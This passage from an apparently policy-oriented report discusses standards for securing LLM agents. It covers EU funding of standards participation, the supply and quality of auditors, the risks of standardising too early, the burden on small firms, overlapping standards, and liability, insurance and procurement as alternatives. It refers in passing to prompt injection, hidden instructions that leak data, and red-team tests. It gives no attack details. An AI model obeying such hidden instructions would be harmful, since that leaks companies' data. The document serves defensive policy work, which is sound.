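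The EU already helps fund organisations that represent small firms, consumers and workers in standards work. This has given groups such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) a place in the discussions, but it hasn't ended complaints about who takes part. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the transparency of the AI standards process and the range of experts on the committee. Public money could also end up paying people to attend more meetings, so it would be better to fund specific tasks, such as resolving the comments on a draft by a set date.

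Auditors may be harder to find than people to write the standards. If 5,000 organisations each needed a yearly test by human attackers, and each test took three people three weeks, the tests would require 45,000 person-weeks a year, or about 1,000 full-time testers working 45 weeks each. Illinois's annual audits from 2028 and California's auditor registry will test whether enough qualified people exist, but both concern frontier developers. They could succeed with a few specialist firms, which would reveal little about whether there are enough auditors to check thousands of ordinary LLM applications.

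More auditors won't help much if they do poor work. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an assessor had found Heartland compliant with the payment-card rules before its breach came to light. Governments could require companies to change auditors periodically and could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests.

### The case against more standards

Some critics would rather wait, because an early standard can make poor practice hard to remove. NIST's 2003 guidance on passwords encouraged complicated rules and regular changes, which led people to choose predictable variations. NIST dropped the advice in 2017, but many organisations kept following it. Agents may be even harder to standardise well. Dunietz says in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the standards community has "barely" worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems.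 These problems are a good reason not to standardise a particular filter or test method now, but a weaker reason to delay standards for limiting access, which security specialists have done for decades.

Standards also burden small firms. A start-up with six employees can't easily spare one to read several standards, and a compulsory test by human attackers could cost more than its product earns. But late standards are a burden too, because without a standard each firm has to work out for itself what the law requires. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, states that delays to standards and national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient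 compliance. Scaling requirements to an agent's powers would help small firms more than exempting them, since an attacker can steal just as much through a small supplier's agent as through a large one's.

Standards bodies can remove some of the overlap between standards. ETSI has mapped its standard to the AI Act, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's guidelines, so a company can reuse some of its evidence of compliance. By 30 September 2026, national bodies also had to withdraw any national standards that conflicted with ETSI's. But no such rule applies to overlapping American guidance or community lists, and a company may still have to prove the same limit on permissions to several assessors.

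Other critics think that liability, insurance or procurement would work faster. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without prescribing how, but a court case can take years, and a victim may be unable to prove that a hidden instruction caused a leak. Insurers can move more quickly. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). But they had many claims to learn from, and nobody yet has comparable data on prompt injection.

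Procurement is probably the fastest of the three, since a large buyer can change its contracts without waiting for a court or a history of claims. More British businesses now require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, which suggests how this might work, although those buyers had an existing certificate to ask for. Without a common standard, a supplier with 50 customers could face 50 different questionnaires. Buyers could reduce this duplication by agreeing on a short set of terms for agents, such as approval before data leaves the company and a test with a program that always obeys the attacker. A standards body could later adopt the terms that worked.
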